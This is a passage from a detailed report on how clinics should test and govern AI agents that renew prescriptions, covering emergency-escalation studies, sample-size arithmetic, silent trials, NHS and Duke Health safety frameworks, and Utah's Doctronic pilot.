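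As with planted errors, staff should know that drills take place but not when. They must be able to abandon a drill if a real emergency arises. A few drills are enough to uncover a wrong phone number or an outdated rota, but not to show that failures are rare.

### Emergency advice from ChatGPT Health

The best-known published test of missed escalation is by Ramaswamy and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. They ran each of 60 cases in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, reassuring or alarming remarks, and obstacles to care such as limited insurance. Of 64 responses to emergencies, 33 (51.6%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

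Those 64 responses came from only four cases, which involved either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. One response mentioned the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but stated that this did not prove immediate danger. The tool had no misses in 128 responses to a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said the tool had trouble with cases that had an "element of time".

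An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The objection has some force because the researchers made the tool choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six newer general-purpose models, but not to ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. On the four emergency cases, the miss rate depended heavily on how they asked and scored the question.

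| Format | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original wording, forced choice of letter | 16.7% |
| Patient's own style, forced choice of letter | 20.8% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 50.0% |

The more natural formats produced more misses, although OpenAI's objection might lead one to expect fewer. Many of the free-text answers counted as misses told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, her glucose was high. Two AI judges had to convert this advice to a single letter on the triage scale, and they chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who checked a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and doubted that the asthma case was an emergency. The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the tool fails in ordinary use, but the retest does not establish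 that the tool is safe.

A renewal clinic can avoid part of this dispute by checking the log for whether its agent passed the case to a person, instead of interpreting what the agent wrote. Replying "Call us if you faint again" without passing the case on would count as a missed escalation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its decision.

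Results for other products and newer versions are mixed. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, another medical AI tool, missed 12.5% of the emergencies on the same cases. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer red flags or referrals than either OpenAI's older models or physicians. That comparison used OpenAI's own evaluation, not the *Nature Medicine* cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used different questions, about breathing problems, and found that ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk cases too low, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

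### Responses to suicidal statements

A renewal agent for psychiatric drugs, such as Legion Health's in Utah, has to recognize patients who are thinking about suicide. When users mention such thoughts, ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with 14 cases, each in 16 versions, and it appeared in only four of the cases. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk. OpenAI's quoted reply addressed the study's design in general.

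This failure would be easy to find before launch. The testers took a case that must escalate and added irrelevant facts. A renewal clinic can run the same test by adding a normal blood pressure reading, a polite greeting or a question about price.

In the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the 15 chatbots rated 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%) too low. All 23 answers recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The answers often identified the person's severe deterioration but treated the lack of active suicidal intent as a reason to wait. All 23 also reported high confidence, so a rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would have caught none of them.

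Newer models did not reliably recognize more emergencies. In four comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same family, the share recognized rose twice, fell once and stayed the same once. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes its own health chatbot.

Recognizing a crisis is only part of responding to it. *Large language models for late-life depression* found a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao. A clinic should therefore label each test case with the required actions as well as the decision to escalate.

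### Triage tools that patients use directly

Some tools are designed to assess patients before a clinician does. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) reports results for two of them, PLT and rPLT, on 10,030 emergency cases. Of the 1,185 cases at the most urgent of five levels, PLT underestimated the urgency of 67.1% and rPLT underestimated that of 85.1%.

How serious these errors are depends on which urgency levels a clinic escalates. Almost all of PLT's errors were off by one level. If a clinic sent the top two levels straight to a clinician, PLT would miss 1.9% of the most urgent cases and rPLT would miss 45.1%. A test of escalation should therefore count the cases that fall on the wrong side of the clinic's own threshold, since a general accuracy score can make two very different tools look similar.

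rPLT calculates urgency from structured case variables, and what the patient tells it during the conversation does not change the result. A single test with a late danger sign would have exposed this.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that the tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of assessments and overestimated it in 8% to 29%, depending on the study. The study that reported the 2% rate may have used a stricter definition that counted only potentially harmful errors. No study reported serious harm from the AI's triage, but the studies may have been too small to detect rare harm.

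### How many emergencies are enough?

An agent that misses no emergencies in a test may simply not have met enough of them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent emergencies without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent escalates all 30 emergencies in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 10%, according to the statistical rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% requires 299 emergencies with no misses, and more if the agent misses any.

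| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The clinic has to choose the number of test cases in advance. If it plans for 299 cases, finds one miss, and then adds cases until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A small test with no failures does not rule out a substantial failure rate. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* reports that none of three models sent a high-risk patient home without urgent evaluation. The reported percentages imply about 20 cases per model, only some of them high-risk. Even if all 20 had been high-risk, the true miss rate could have been as high as 14%. The same calculation applies to the clinic's drills, where the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 successes in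 a row.

The cases also have to differ from one another, because rewording one fainting case 299 times tests only that case. The 128 responses to textbook emergencies in the ChatGPT Health study would give an upper limit of 2.3% if they were independent, but they came from only four conditions and provide little evidence about others. Weilnhammer and colleagues accounted for the reuse of 28 cases across 15 chatbots, which gave their 5.5% miss rate a 95% interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. If their 415 trials had been independent, the interval would have been roughly 4% to 8%.

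Written and simulated cases are the practical way to get enough emergencies for testing before launch. If 2% of requests are emergencies, collecting 299 real ones would take about 15,000 requests, and the clinic should not learn its miss rate from patients who were harmed.

A clinic might use human error rates to help choose its limit, but the published figures are hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency department visits in which staff underestimated the urgency of 3.3% of all visits. The 5.5% figure for the chatbots is a share of emergencies only.

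### The cost of false alarms

An agent that escalates every case will never miss an emergency, so the test must count false alarms as well as misses. Suppose 1,000 requests include 20 emergencies. The escalation rule catches 95% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and does not escalate 90% of the other requests (its specificity). It would therefore escalate 19 emergencies, miss one, and raise 98 false alarms.

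The rule catches 19 of the 20 emergencies. It also flags 10% of the other 980 requests, or 98. A person therefore receives 117 cases, about one in six of which are emergencies. The table compares this rule with three others.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Sent to a person | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 19 | 98 | 117 | 16% |
| 95% | 95% | 19 | 49 | 68 | 28% |
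| 95% | 99% | 19 | 10 | 29 | 66% |
| 100% | 80% | 20 | 196 | 216 | 9% |

At four minutes each, the 98 false alarms take up six and a half hours of a physician's time. In a clinic with 100 requests a day, the rule would send her about 12 cases daily, and she has time to review 15. The rule in the last row catches one more emergency but raises 98 more false alarms. If that emergency is a patient whose throat is swelling, the extra reviews may well be worthwhile, but only if the clinic has staff to do them. Otherwise the physician will start to hurry and may dismiss a real emergency as another false alarm.

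Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate the urgency of other cases more. The chatbots mostly ranked the cases in a sensible order but differed in where they drew the lines between urgency levels. When the researchers moved those lines for each chatbot, accuracy improved and the chatbots missed no additional emergencies. A clinic whose agent raises too many alarms should therefore try adjusting the threshold before looking for another model.

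A test with a high share of emergencies can hide how often a rule raises false alarms. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, 25 of the 50 cases were emergencies. With that mix, the first rule in the table would flag 525 of 1,000 cases, and 475 of those flags (90%) would be correct. When emergencies make up 2% of requests, only 16% of the rule's flags are correct. A clinic can include extra emergencies in its test to measure sensitivity, but it has to use its real case mix to estimate the physician's workload.

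### What simulated patients cannot show

Zhu and colleagues caution that their checks on the simulated patients do not establish clinical validity or readiness for use. The simulated patients can disclose only what someone recorded. If no nurse recorded a salt substitute, for example, no simulated patient will mention one, and the agent will not lose points for failing to ask about it.

Simulated patients also give unusually complete information. In the psychiatric test, an AI model wrote the patients' messages, which had a median length of 564 words and included every fact needed for the decision. Few people would type that much into a renewal chat. Using a different model to write the messages changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the choice of model mattered little, but this does not show that real patients would write similarly.

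Real patients may also lie to get what they want. A woman who realizes that reporting a faint will delay her tablets may say she hasn't fainted. Testers can instruct a simulated patient to lie, but they would have to guess how often real patients do. A silent trial on real requests gives a better idea of how patients write, though it can't show how they react to an agent's advice.

A simulation also cannot show whether patients follow the advice they are given. In one study of real users in the systematic review, 53% of the people the tool classed as emergencies had no emergency department visit within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or not needed to go. The figure is still a reason for a renewal service to have the clinician phone the patient who fainted, even though the agent has already told her to seek emergency care.

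## What evidence should be shown before part of the workflow is released?

An agent that passes its escalation tests can still draft ordinary renewals badly, and the physician may approve the bad drafts. A clinic therefore needs evidence from its own patients and staff about both the drafts and the people who review them. It needs this evidence for each part of the workflow, because the same model can be safe for one group of drugs and unsafe for another.

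### Why the evidence belongs to a slice

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 renewals, 900 for hay fever tablets and 100 for the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan. It gets two of the hay fever drafts and eight of the sacubitril-valsartan drafts wrong. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but its accuracy for sacubitril-valsartan is only 92%. Renewing that drug depends on blood tests that another clinic may hold, while renewing a hay fever tablet depends on almost nothing in the record. The gap can be much wider, as when Qiu and colleagues tested a small model that did well on seven acute conditions but badly on mixed specialties.

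The evidence a workflow supplies to a model also matters. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the evidence supplied with each question. Clinicians wrote the evidence for one condition, and for another they added a sentence that was distracting or partly contradicted the rest. Other evidence came from software that gathered passages from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site. Safety and accuracy did not move together, so a clinic can't assume that a more accurate setup is also safer. The researchers treat results with the clinicians' original evidence as the best a model could achieve with perfect information. A vendor's demonstration on tidy records probably measures something close to that best case.

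Testing by slice can take a lot of work. Utah's list has about 190 drugs, and no clinic will run a separate trial for each. Some evidence carries over, because patient matching, emergency escalation and the off switch work the same way for every drug. Drugs with the same requirements can also share a slice. For example, lisinopril could be grouped with ramipril, a closely related drug that requires the same blood tests.

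### Past cases from the clinic's own files

The easiest evidence to collect comes from requests the clinic has already handled. The agent drafts a decision for each one, and two pharmacists judge whether the draft was right. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a chapter on clinical AI, advises against relying on the vendor's data instead, even if they include similar institutions, because patients and record-keeping differ from place to place.

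Testing on past cases can make the agent look better than it is. For example, a potassium result that arrived three weeks after the request is now in the record, and the agent will read it unless someone hides everything filed after the request. The records also contain only the answers to questions that staff asked, so they can't be used to test the agent's own interview. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI, notes that such tests can substantially overestimate reliability because real care involves interruptions, time pressure and incomplete information.

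### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the agent works on live requests while its output stays hidden from the people treating the patients. Physicians decide each request as they did before.

*The silent trial* shows that silent testing can reveal a failure that earlier testing missed. Researchers had built a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. In earlier testing its AUC was 0.90, where 1 means the model ranks every blocked kidney above every unblocked one and 0.5 is chance. In the silent trial the AUC fell to 0.50. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had shifted. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent data sets.

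The results should be broken down by month, because an average can hide a decline. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay* gives monthly results for a model that predicted how long children would stay at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital, covering 1,052 admissions over six months. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends recording missing data, delays, and how often the model is used on patients it was not built for. For a renewal agent, the most useful extra figure may be the number of patients whose potassium result exists somewhere the agent can't access. A pharmacist could estimate this by phoning outside laboratories about a sample of patients.

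A silent trial can also measure human error with little extra work. The physicians are deciding the same requests as the agent, so the pharmacists can judge the physicians' decisions and the agent's drafts without knowing which is which.

An agent that questions patients can't be completely silent, however, because its interview may change what patients later tell their physician. Staff could ask patients its fixed questions and type in the answers, but that would leave the interview untested. Emergencies are a harder problem, because if the agent notices that a patient fainted and the physician has missed it, the clinic could hardly justify hiding this until the trial ends. A clinical safety officer who does not treat the patients could see emergency flags immediately and step in, though this would make the trial slightly less silent.

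There is no agreed way to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a global review, led by the university's researchers, that found no formal guidelines and large differences in method. Some trials used measures with no clinical value. The same researchers lead work on guidance, and one of them, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory. Until there is a standard, a clinic can learn little from a vendor's statement that its agent "completed a silent trial" unless it knows what the vendor measured.

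### The agent and the reviewer together

A silent trial can't show how many errors a physician would stop, because nobody reviews the drafts during it. To measure this, the clinic can save the drafts, add known errors and have the duty physicians review them. The clinic has already settled the patients' requests by then, so a missed error harms nobody.

Reviewers will probably perform better in the test than in their ordinary work, because the test has to contain far more errors. If the agent is wrong once in 300 drafts, a test with that error rate would need 18,000 drafts to include 60 errors.

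### Patient groups, the off switch and reviewers' time

An agent can perform well overall but badly for patients who use an interpreter, have kidney disease or attend several clinics. The clinic should name the groups it will check before it looks at the data. If it checks 20 groups that all have the same true error rate, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look worse by luck. A real problem can also be missed in a small group, because finding no errors in a few cases is weak evidence that the error rate is low. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* pairs subgroup checks with stress tests on unusual inputs during the silent stage. For a renewal agent, such inputs could include a blurred photograph of a label or a patient with two records.

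To test the off switch, staff can pause the agent while orders are waiting and ask the pharmacy whether any arrived. They can also disconnect the laboratory link and check whether the agent stops drafting. A successful test shows only that the stop worked that day with that software version, but a failed test is decisive. Under Liu and Liu's scheme for machines that handle patients, an institution must restrict, redesign or refuse an action that fails its recovery criteria.

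The clinic can gather evidence about reviewers' time by timing the joint test and comparing the result with the rota. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* requires a team to document the burden of review, among other things, before it moves an AI tool to the next level of use. A test in a quiet week can't measure the workload in flu season, so the clinic should also check how many requests it received in its busiest month.

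### Why the limits come first

People who see the results before they choose a limit can easily persuade themselves that the results are good enough. A vendor has a contract at stake, and a medical director may already have promised the board that the agent will start in spring. A result of 2.6% may sound low to a committee that hasn't set a limit, but if the committee had already agreed on 2%, somebody would have to argue openly for changing it.

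A related problem is that repeated testing gives an unsafe agent more chances to pass by luck. If the agent has a 5% chance of passing each test, and the clinic tests it up to five times with minor changes that don't help, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The clinic should therefore use new cases for each retest and keep the failed attempts on file.

A limit also has to be a number. *Audit-as-code* compared a full release gate with a simpler one that checked only whether the required documents existed. According to the paper, the simpler gate let through about 40% of the cases that failed on safety. A committee that checks only for documents can have a test report, a monitoring plan and a training manual, and still release an agent that the test report shows is unsafe.

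### Duke Health's checkpoints

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has one of the best-documented systems for staged release. Its Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight has reviewed algorithms since January 2021. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that its portfolio contained 52 models. Duke requires developers to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including rules that clinicians wrote by consensus (Duke AI Health, *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*). Developers might therefore have to register a renewal agent's escalation conditions even if those conditions were used without AI.

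Duke Health divides an algorithm's life into design, selection or development, then testing, demonstration and deployment. A committee keeps the registry and evaluates each tool at checkpoints. The table summarizes the evidence on the shorter "fast track" forms, which are drafts from May 2024.

| Checkpoint | What the team has to show | Evidence on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Potential | The tool is worth pursuing | Registration, the model's inputs and weights or the vendor's description, reasons for any local decision threshold |
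| Real-World Readiness | The tool is ready for patients | Results on prospective data, a chart review of a small representative group, updated risks, missing data, a monitoring plan, training materials, screenshots and a fact sheet for users |
| Sustained Impact | The tool works in use | A monitoring report on performance, clinical impact and adoption, another chart review, an updated monitoring plan |

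All three forms call for an overall assessment of risks and benefits, including the possible effects of false positives, false negatives and hallucinations. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) requires a monitoring plan that covers both performance and fairness and includes criteria for updating or retiring the tool. The committee may also require research ethics board approval before clinical use.

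The system suits releasing one part of a workflow at a time fairly well. The team has to document changes to a tool's inputs, thresholds or intended decisions that could affect its regulatory status, so adding sacubitril-valsartan to an agent that handles lisinopril could bring it back to the committee. But the forms list "potential supportive evidence" and set no pass marks, which leaves a lot to the committee's judgment. Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) also leaves the fairness row blank, though the monitoring report may cover fairness.

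ABCDS is still running in 2026, and Duke Health describes it as its flagship initiative. A small clinic couldn't set up a similar committee, but it could use the forms.

### The NHS standards

England has two national standards for the safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or practice that uses the software. Both require a risk assessment, as NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains. A renewal agent would therefore need one assessment from its developer, who knows how the software can fail, and another from the clinic, which knows which staff will be on duty if a failure occurs.

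Each organization appoints a clinical safety officer to oversee the work. The officer's main tool is the hazard log. For every way in which the software could harm a patient, the log gives the cause, the possible harm, how severe and how likely it is, the measures that reduce the risk, and the risk that remains. One entry for the renewal agent might read:

- **Hazard:** the agent renews lisinopril on the basis of an old potassium result.
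- **Cause:** the patient has a duplicate record.
- **Possible harm:** high potassium goes untreated and disturbs the heart's rhythm.
- **Controls:** a clerk settles ambiguous matches, and a pharmacist checks a weekly sample.
- **Remaining risk:** a duplicate under a misspelled name reaches neither the clerk nor that week's sample.

The safety case is an argument, based on the log, that the software is safe enough to use. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the organisation issues a "clinical authority to release" for products that go through one of its own assurance schemes, after its safety group has reviewed the risk management plan, safety case report and hazard log. Silent trials can supply part of the evidence. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team ran its X-ray software with the output hidden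 from radiologists, then used the findings to prepare a DCB0160 safety case.

The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018, before anyone was building agents like this one. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 identified AI governance as a gap. They also wanted the standards to remain mandatory, with stricter requirements for higher risks and better enforcement. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England will publish a response before it revises the standards.

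The legal force of these standards is not entirely clear. NHS England's guidance calls compliance "legally required", but its review says health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which is a weaker duty. Parliament has since allowed for a duty to comply, from July 2025 for health bodies and from February 2026 for IT providers. Future versions of the standards will probably impose that duty.

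### Safety cases and the autonomy safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the part of the workflow that handles lisinopril renewals, the main claim might be that no more than 1 in 500 renewals sent to the pharmacy is wrong. The smaller claims would be that the agent opens the right record, finds the relevant results and seldom drafts a wrong renewal, and that physicians stop most of the wrong ones.

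Gaps are easier to find in a written argument than in a folder of test reports. A reader might notice that every result about potassium depends on the agent being able to see the hospital's laboratory data. But the people who write the argument usually want the release to go ahead, and they may collect supporting evidence without looking for evidence against it. Someone who gains nothing from the release should read the argument and try to refute it.

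In a November 2026 *JMIR* viewpoint, Liu and Liu propose an "autonomy safety case" for agents. Whereas an ordinary safety case is an argument that software is safe enough to use, this one is meant to justify how much authority the agent has over a particular task. It includes evidence from the place where the agent will work and lists the remaining risks. A separate document, the automation scope of practice, records what the agent may do and under which conditions, like a nurse's scope of practice.

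If a supporting condition fails, the institution withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. Suppose an agent may send lisinopril renewals by itself as long as the hospital laboratory's results arrive daily. If the results stop arriving, the agent drops from A3 to A2, and a physician approves each order until they resume. Renewals are somewhat slower, but the clinic can continue them if a physician is free to take over.

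Liu and Liu's proposal is conceptual. They apply their scheme to existing systems and hypothetical cases to show how the reasoning works, and they say this does not establish that delegated action is safe. They call for independent studies of whether institutions can use the scheme, how much work it takes and whether it affects care.

### What the Peterson workshop said about blood-pressure care

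In November 2025, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held a workshop in Washington on autonomous care, with participants from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms, universities and federal agencies. The workshop report, published in February 2026, uses blood-pressure treatment as one of its two examples. About 120 million US adults have high blood pressure, and only one in four of them has it under control.

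PHTI describes four levels of autonomy for prescribing:

| Level | Who changes the medication | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | The clinician, after looking at the trends | Randomized trials |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The AI recommends, and the clinician must approve | Randomized trials |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | The AI tells the patient to change the dose, and clinicians step in only if a safety threshold is crossed | Pilots of autonomous coaching |
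| 4. Full autonomy | The AI starts and adjusts drugs without a clinician | None; hypothetical |

The trials at the lower levels are weak evidence for a move to levels 3 and 4, although the report cites them as support. They found better adherence to guidelines and modest reductions in blood pressure, but a clinician approved every change, so they can't show how patients would fare without that approval. The coaching trial that the report cites for level 3 gave patients lifestyle advice and had no comparison group.

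The participants felt strongly that the workflow should be compared with the care patients get now, because only about half receive what guidelines recommend. They also wanted evidence about the full workflow, including the devices and human oversight, and preferred clinical outcomes, such as time to blood-pressure control, to process measures. They disagreed about how much evidence to require. Some thought it infeasible to run randomized trials for every model, let alone every version. A large academic hospital might expect local validation, while a poorer system might accept less.

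"Principles-based validation", an idea from the workshop, conflicts with testing by slice. A company would validate its logic for adjusting doses once, and would then only have to show that later products with the same logic conform to it. This would avoid a lot of repeated testing, but it would miss errors unrelated to the logic, such as one clinic's software failing to connect to a laboratory. A sensible compromise might be to accept the company's evidence for the dosing rules and require local evidence for the data and the reviewers.

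The report also proposes minimum safety requirements that could become stricter if adverse events increase, and more targeted as people learn how a tool fails. This is compatible with setting limits in advance, as long as nobody changes a test's limit after the test has begun.

### An acceptance sheet for lisinopril

An acceptance sheet puts the evidence for one slice of the workflow on a single page. The invented example below covers lisinopril renewals at an unchanged dose for adults with a potassium result from the past six months, starting with the request and ending when the order reaches the pharmacy. A physician approves every order. The clinic wrote the first three columns and named the owners before testing began.

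| Claim | Test | Limit | Result | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts are right on past cases | 400 of the clinic's past requests | Wrong renewals below 2%, on a cautious estimate | 3 wrong; cautious estimate 1.9% | Lead pharmacist | Accept |
| Drafts are right on live cases | Silent trial of 600 requests over 40 working days | Same | 2 wrong; cautious estimate 1.0% | Clinical safety officer | Accept |
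| The agent escalates emergencies | 299 written cases | No misses | No misses | Clinical safety officer | Accept |
| Few wrong renewals get past the agent and physician together | 300 drafts, 60 with planted errors | At most 1 in 500, on a cautious estimate | 24 errors missed; about 1 in 200 | Clinical safety officer | Refuse |
| Same, with a new review screen | 300 other drafts, 60 with new planted errors | Same | 6 errors missed; about 1 in 550 | Clinical safety officer | Accept |
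| Drafts are right for patients who use an interpreter | Their cases in the silent trial | Wrong drafts of any kind below 5%, with 95% confidence | None wrong in 48; could still be 6% | Lead pharmacist | Accept with conditions |
| The stop and fallback work | 12 drills | All pass in one round | 11 passed; all 12 after a repair | IT manager | Accept |
| Physicians have time | Timed reviews | 15 drafts in the hour set aside, or 4 minutes each | 5 minutes each with the new screen | Medical director | Accept with conditions |

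The cautious estimates use the upper Wilson bound, which allows for sample size. In the silent trial, 2 of 600 renewals were wrong, a raw rate of 0.33%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.0%. In the first joint test, physicians missed 24 of 60 planted errors, a raw rate of 40% and a cautious estimate of 51%. Multiplying the two cautious estimates gives 0.51%, or about 1 wrong renewal in 200. The raw rates would have given 1 in 750, well inside the limit, and a clinic that had not decided in advance which figures to use would have been tempted to choose them.

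After that refusal, the clinic changed the screen so that the physician has to enter the date and source of the latest potassium result before the draft appears. She then missed 6 of 60 planted errors. A cautious estimate of her miss rate is 18%, which gives about 1 wrong renewal in 550. This is still an estimate, because it assumes that the planted errors resemble the agent's real ones and that physicians will be as careful when errors are rare.

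The better screen also made each review a minute longer, so the physician can handle 12 drafts a day instead of 15. If the clinic had timed the reviews with the old screen and measured missed errors with the new one, it would have approved a service it couldn't staff.

The agent made no mistakes with patients who use an interpreter, but the clinic would need 59 error-free cases to rule out an error rate of 5%. Staff therefore keep handling these patients' cases while the clinic continues the silent trial for them. This protects them from an unproven agent but may make them wait longer than other patients, so the restriction needs an end date.

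The governance committee accepts with conditions: drafts are capped at 12 a day, staff handle requests from patients who use an interpreter, and a physician approves every order. A refusal in any row stops the release unless the clinic fixes the fault or narrows the part of the workflow being released so that the row no longer applies. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI that changes after release, has similar outcomes: approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. In its sepsis example, differences between hospitals led to conditional approval, and a drop below a fixed performance reference led to clinical review.

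The same results would not justify letting the agent send orders by itself. With no physician to stop errors, the cautious estimate would be 1 wrong renewal in 100, five times the limit. The clinic would have to start a new sheet for that part of the workflow, and it would have to reopen the current sheet after any later change to the model.

### Does this delay useful tools?

This testing takes about three months, during which patients keep waiting for renewals. Participants in the Peterson workshop worried that overly high standards would slow innovation, raise costs and deny care to people whose real alternative is no treatment. Their concern is reasonable. A patient who runs out of lisinopril because no physician had time for her request is also harmed, but the agent's hazard log will not record that harm.

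Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would give a state 90 days to decide whether to license a company that provides care through AI. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a two-year provisional license on its own sworn statement. It would receive a full license once its service performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa this year. Ninety days is nearly enough for the lisinopril tests, so the deadline isn't unreasonable, but if an overworked agency missed it, the agent would be approved without review.

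Bruce reports that the AMA takes the opposite view, that evidence must justify giving agents clinical authority. Researchers have also warned that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they evaluate it. In ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg question whether widely used tools improve patients' outcomes.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the evidence required depends on the risk, an approach that both the Peterson participants and the NHS focus groups supported. For hay fever tablets with a physician's approval, a clinic might accept 59 past cases without an error and a working off switch, evidence that would take a week or two to gather. Lisinopril with a physician's approval would need the full sheet. Before sending lisinopril orders without approval, the agent would need to produce 1,351 drafts in a row without a wrong renewal to meet the 1-in-500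 limit.

At 12 drafts a day, collecting those 1,351 cases would take about 113 working days. Patients would not have to wait for the collection to finish, because the agent would already be preparing renewals for a physician to approve, and the clinic could count the agent's errors during that time. Only the last step, in which renewals go out without a physician reviewing them first, would be delayed.

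Scaling the evidence to a clinic's budget can go wrong. The workshop report suggests that poorer health systems may accept lower thresholds when the alternative is demonstrably worse. That may be right for evidence that a tool improves care, since even a modest benefit helps people who now have no care. Lower thresholds are harder to defend for evidence that the tool can be switched off and does not miss emergencies, because a patient who faints needs the same response wherever she lives.

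## What happens to review after release?

The lisinopril agent in the example went live with a physician approving every order. If it does well for six months, the medical director will want to spend the physician's hour on something else. By then the developer may have updated the model and the laboratory may have changed its software, in which case the evidence that justified release came from a slightly different service. The clinic has to decide how far it can reduce review and how it would notice if it had cut too much.

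In its pilot with Doctronic, Utah tried to plan the reduction of human review in advance. The state has published the contract, a policy memo and its answer to critics.

### What Utah and Doctronic signed

Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The agreement lasts 12 months from signature and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The attached list contains 192 drugs in nine classes. The cardiovascular class has about 40, from omega-3 capsules to flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them. Doctronic may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start one, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The agreement limits how many renewals patients can have before they must see a clinician in person or by video, but it does not give the number.

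In the first phase, the signed agreement requires a physician to review renewals in advance "for the first 250 patients", with no separate count for each class of drug. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, also counts patients. Many news reports, including those in Fortune (2026) and IT Brief UK, instead describe this phase as 250 reviewed renewals in each class of drug. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, describes the count by class as Doctronic's own requirement.

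Doctronic may be counting 250 reviews for each class, which is stricter than its contract requires. Nine classes would need 2,250 reviews, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so a count by class would explain why the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing gives another explanation in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), which is that Doctronic must show consistent safety in phase 1 before phase 2 begins. That would make 250 reviews a minimum. Neither the letter nor the agreement sets a numerical threshold for consistent safety.

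If physicians reviewed 250 independent renewals and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1.2%, by the rule of three. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the service in its first year. An error rate of 1.2% would mean 120 errors in 10,000 renewals.

If spread evenly over 192 drugs, 250 reviews come to about 1.3 per drug, which is very weak evidence for any one of them. Counting reviews by drug class would help, but 250 good aspirin renewals could then also clear rivaroxaban, a blood thinner in the same class that can cause fatal bleeding.

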